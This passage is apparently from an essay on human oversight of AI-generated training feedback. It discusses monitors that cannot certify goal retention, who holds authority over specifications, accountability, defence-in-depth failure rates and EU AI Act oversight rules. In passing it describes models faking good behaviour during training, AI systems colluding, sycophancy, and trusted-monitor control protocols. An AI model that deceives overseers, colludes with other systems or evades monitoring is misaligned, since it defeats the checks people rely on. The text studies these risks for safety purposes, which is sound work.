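Li and colleagues give two cases in which the document alone was not enough. The Australian government published a Deloitte report that quoted a nonexistent passage from a federal court judgment, and the error came out only after a university researcher alerted the media. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. A program that searches a publication database should catch many of those false citations, probably more reliably than a tired reader.

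The proof rules out certainty, but a monitor can still be useful. If 200 runs leave the same record and the system kept its goal in 190 of them, a monitor that always outputs "kept" is right 95% of the time. It also misses all ten failures, and a developer needs outside evidence to know that the system kept its goal in 190 runs and not 100. For each system, the developer has to establish whether runs in which it kept its goal and runs in which it didn't can leave the same record.

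### The right to set the standard

Comparing a file with a register works only if someone had the authority to approve the version in the register. Li and colleagues call the person or institution with that authority the principal, as distinct from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve. In the running example, the developer is the principal, and a child whose parent asks about a medicine is a beneficiary.

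No theorem establishes that people must have the final say, and the researchers treat the question as normative. They conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes. This conclusion follows partly from their assumptions, because they limit it to such systems and define the principal as a person or an institution.

I think the argument holds despite that objection, because being good at applying a rule is different from being entitled to change it. A model might predict how a parliament will vote better than its members can, but the prediction doesn't make a bill law. If B came to apply the specification more consistently than any person, that would be a good reason to let B do the labelling, but it would not entitle B to rewrite the specification.

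It can be hard to tell whether an instruction applies a standard or changes it. If the specification says to recommend a doctor for "serious" symptoms, B's developers may ask whether a fever of 39 °C in a two-year-old counts. The answer clarifies what the principal already intended. If the developers tell B to prefer answers that recommend a doctor for every fever, they have set a new standard, which requires the principal's authority. Developers can check for such changes by rerunning B with the new instructions on pairs whose labels the principal has already endorsed. If the new instructions reverse 30 of 500 labels, for example, someone with authority should decide whether to adopt those instructions.

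A standard can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Yi and colleagues showed that repeated selection moves a model towards the answers its verifier rates highly. If B favours long answers, C learns to write them, although no one approved a preference for length. Controlling the text of the specification therefore achieves little without evidence that the labels follow it. The argument from authority supports both having people approve every change to the specification and checking a sample of labels.

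Giving people the final say doesn't settle which people should have that authority. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. A company's own rules may fully entitle it to adopt a specification that serves its users badly.

### Someone to answer for the result

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's rules. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. Li and colleagues take the case to show that an institution is responsible for whatever its system states, and that would hold whether or not an employee had approved the statement.

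Responsibility of this kind requires that whoever answers for the result had real control over it, but not that a person reviewed every item. Li and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which meaningful human control has two conditions. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a designer or user who understands the system and its consequences.

Elish argues in *Moral crumple zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for what happened despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

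A data reviewer could easily end up in that position. Imagine that 20 of the 10,000 pairs reward a wrong dose, and a contractor reads a random 300. The chance that the contractor sees none of the 20 is about

$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

The batch then goes into training with a note that a person reviewed it. If C later gives a parent a wrong dose, the note will make the contractor look responsible, though the contractor probably never saw a faulty pair and did not choose the sample size. It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they control.

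| Person | Controls | Can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Their own labels | Honest and careful labelling |
| Head of the data team | The judge, the sample and the time per pair | Whether the checks could have found serious errors |
| Executive who approves C | Release, and use of C in the next round | Going ahead on the evidence available |

Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because officials point to the overseer instead of fixing the system or asking whether to use it at all. Many policies let governments use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, although the evidence suggests that people often can't do what the policy expects of them. Green proposes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm, and show that the proposed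 oversight works, before adopting it.

The label "human-reviewed" on a dataset could have the same effect. Green's and Elish's arguments count against using reviewers who reassure everyone but can't change much, and neither gives a reason to excuse developers from responsibility. A developer who relies on a human check should be able to say what share of planted errors the reviewers catch and how often their objections have stopped a batch.

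### The case for fewer human checks

People are slow and inconsistent, and they sometimes overturn correct verdicts. Where a formal verifier exists, it is usually a better check than a person. Li and colleagues give checking proofs, compiling programs and reconciling payments as examples. If a program marks 10,000 sums correctly and a person overturns 1% of the verdicts, the person adds 100 errors.

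But a verifier can only catch problems with the property it tests. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the student model became misaligned even though every mathematics solution reached the right answer.

The value of a human veto depends on how good the person's judgement is. Li and colleagues cite the off-switch game, a simple model in which a robot is unsure whether its action serves a person's goal. The robot does better to leave the person able to switch it off, as long as the person judges correctly. The same reasoning applies to releasing C. Say there is a 60% chance that C does good worth 10 units and a 40% chance that it does harm worth 10. Releasing it unchecked is worth 6 − 4 = 2 units on average. If a reviewer can block the release, and is wrong a share $\varepsilon$ of the time in either case, the average becomes

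$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon \times 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

A perfect reviewer raises the value to 6 units, and one who is wrong 20% of the time raises it to 4. A reviewer who is wrong half the time lowers it to 1, which is worse than no review. The calculation would be the same if the reviewer were a program, so it supports having a good check, whether a person or a program does it.

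Developers can also improve models in loops that involve few people. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency, which means judging groups of related answers together instead of one at a time. For example, a user might ask twice whether aspirin is suitable for a child with a fever, once hinting that it is and once that it isn't. A sycophantic model agrees both times. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other, and a program or a judge model can detect this without having the right answer.

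Their consistency score $\phi$ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to add it to an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Pres and colleagues treat AI feedback as a special case of training for consistency, in which training brings a model's behaviour into line with its own evaluations. They also propose having a model write prompts that make it break its own rules, then training it to resist them. Such loops can run largely without human supervision. The paper advises developers to use human feedback sparingly and not as the gold standard, since people are easily swayed by plausible explanations.

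That advice fits what experiments have found about reviewers, but consistency can't replace a reference. A model that recommends aspirin both times scores 0, and so does one that warns against it both times. Telling which is right requires medical knowledge. Pres and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a model could avoid contradictions by giving uselessly cautious answers, so they would combine consistency with ordinary training. Their method for teaching a model to state its confidence accurately needs correct answers from an outside source. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

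*Position* makes a reasonable case for letting models find contradictions that people would take a long time to find. It offers an argument and case studies but does not test a pipeline without people. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for closed loops. Their agents improved small models for up to 48 hours at a time, but people had chosen and inspected the benchmarks first.

### Safeguards that fail together

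A developer might argue that several automated checks together are enough, even though none is fully reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that this approach, known as defence in depth, depends heavily on whether the checks fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but if they always fail in the same cases, they give no more protection than one.

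Even a small overlap matters. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which a common weakness defeats every safeguard, and $q$ the chance that each one fails in the remaining cases. The chance that all $k$ safeguards fail is then

$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

With $s$ at 1% and $q$ at 9.1%, each safeguard still fails about 10% of the time overall. Two fail together in 1.8% of cases, three in 1.07%, and ten in 1.00%, so adding more of the same kind after the third barely lowers the risk that all of them fail.

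Dung and Mai compared seven methods of training safe models against seven conditions that might make them fail. The table shows their ratings for five of the methods. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.

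| Could this condition defeat the method? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
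| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Dung and Mai's analysis, human feedback and AI feedback share five weaknesses, and AI feedback has a sixth, collusion. Replacing the AI that gives feedback with a person would therefore remove only the risk of collusion. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition makes both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate.

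The researchers based the ratings on judgement, not measurement, and call their analysis exploratory. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification, another method, is listed as not vulnerable to deception in the table but described as possibly vulnerable in the text. The analysis leaves out monitoring and the testing of finished models, which might add more independent protection. It does mean that the number of safeguards is poor evidence of safety, though it doesn't prove that automated safeguards can never be enough. Kohli measured an example of the same problem, in which nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

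Developers can measure how often their safeguards miss the same faults by planting faults in their own pipeline. If two safeguards each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, and their misses are independent, about two faults would get past both. If both miss the same 15, the second safeguard catches only five of the 20 faults that got past the first. The test covers only faults that someone thought to plant.

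Combining human and AI oversight has some experimental support. Li and colleagues cite work in which a weaker, trusted model and a small number of human audits made it safer to use a stronger, untrusted model. The audits added information that another copy of the monitor could not have supplied.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight, training data and disclosure in separate articles.

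| Article | Covers | Applies from | Must a person review AI feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems in use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| 10 | Data used to train and test high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| 53 | Documentation and disclosure for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

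For most systems, people must be able to step in but don't have to approve each output. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

B produces its labels before any of this happens. Even if C is later used in a recruitment tool, Article 14 covers human oversight of the tool and doesn't require anyone to have read the 10,000 pairs.

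Article 14 also does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules will apply first to systems listed in Annex III of the Act and later to those under Annex I, which concerns products that already have EU safety rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight bodies.

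The data rules are closer to the running example. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must manage how they label and clean data, state what they assume the data measure, and look for gaps. They must also examine the data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That phrase fits a loop in which C writes the next round's data, though lawmakers may have been thinking of systems already in use. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer may well need human labels to show that the data meet these requirements, but the article doesn't mention a human reviewer or rule out a judge model.

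General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules, which date from 2 August 2025 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. This must cover training methods and, if applicable, the source of the data and how the provider selected and filtered it, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risks.

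Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover this duty. The official template has an item for synthetic data. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), describes this item as data a provider creates, or has created for it, with other AI models, for example by distillation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the required detail varies between kinds of data to protect trade secrets. Readers can therefore learn that a provider used synthetic data, but Article 53 doesn't require the provider to say how much of it a person read.

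None of these three articles requires a person to review AI feedback. Training C on 10,000 verdicts from B that nobody had looked at would not by itself breach Article 14 or Article 53. If C is part of a high-risk system, Article 10 will require evidence about the data, but the developer can decide how to produce it.

A developer could ask an outside auditor to test that evidence. But an auditor who sees only the developer's own reports has the same problem as a monitor that reads only the system's record. To test the oversight in the running example, the auditor would need the provenance records, the human labels and the results of earlier checks. The auditor would also need permission to draw a new random sample of pairs and have people label them without seeing B's verdicts.
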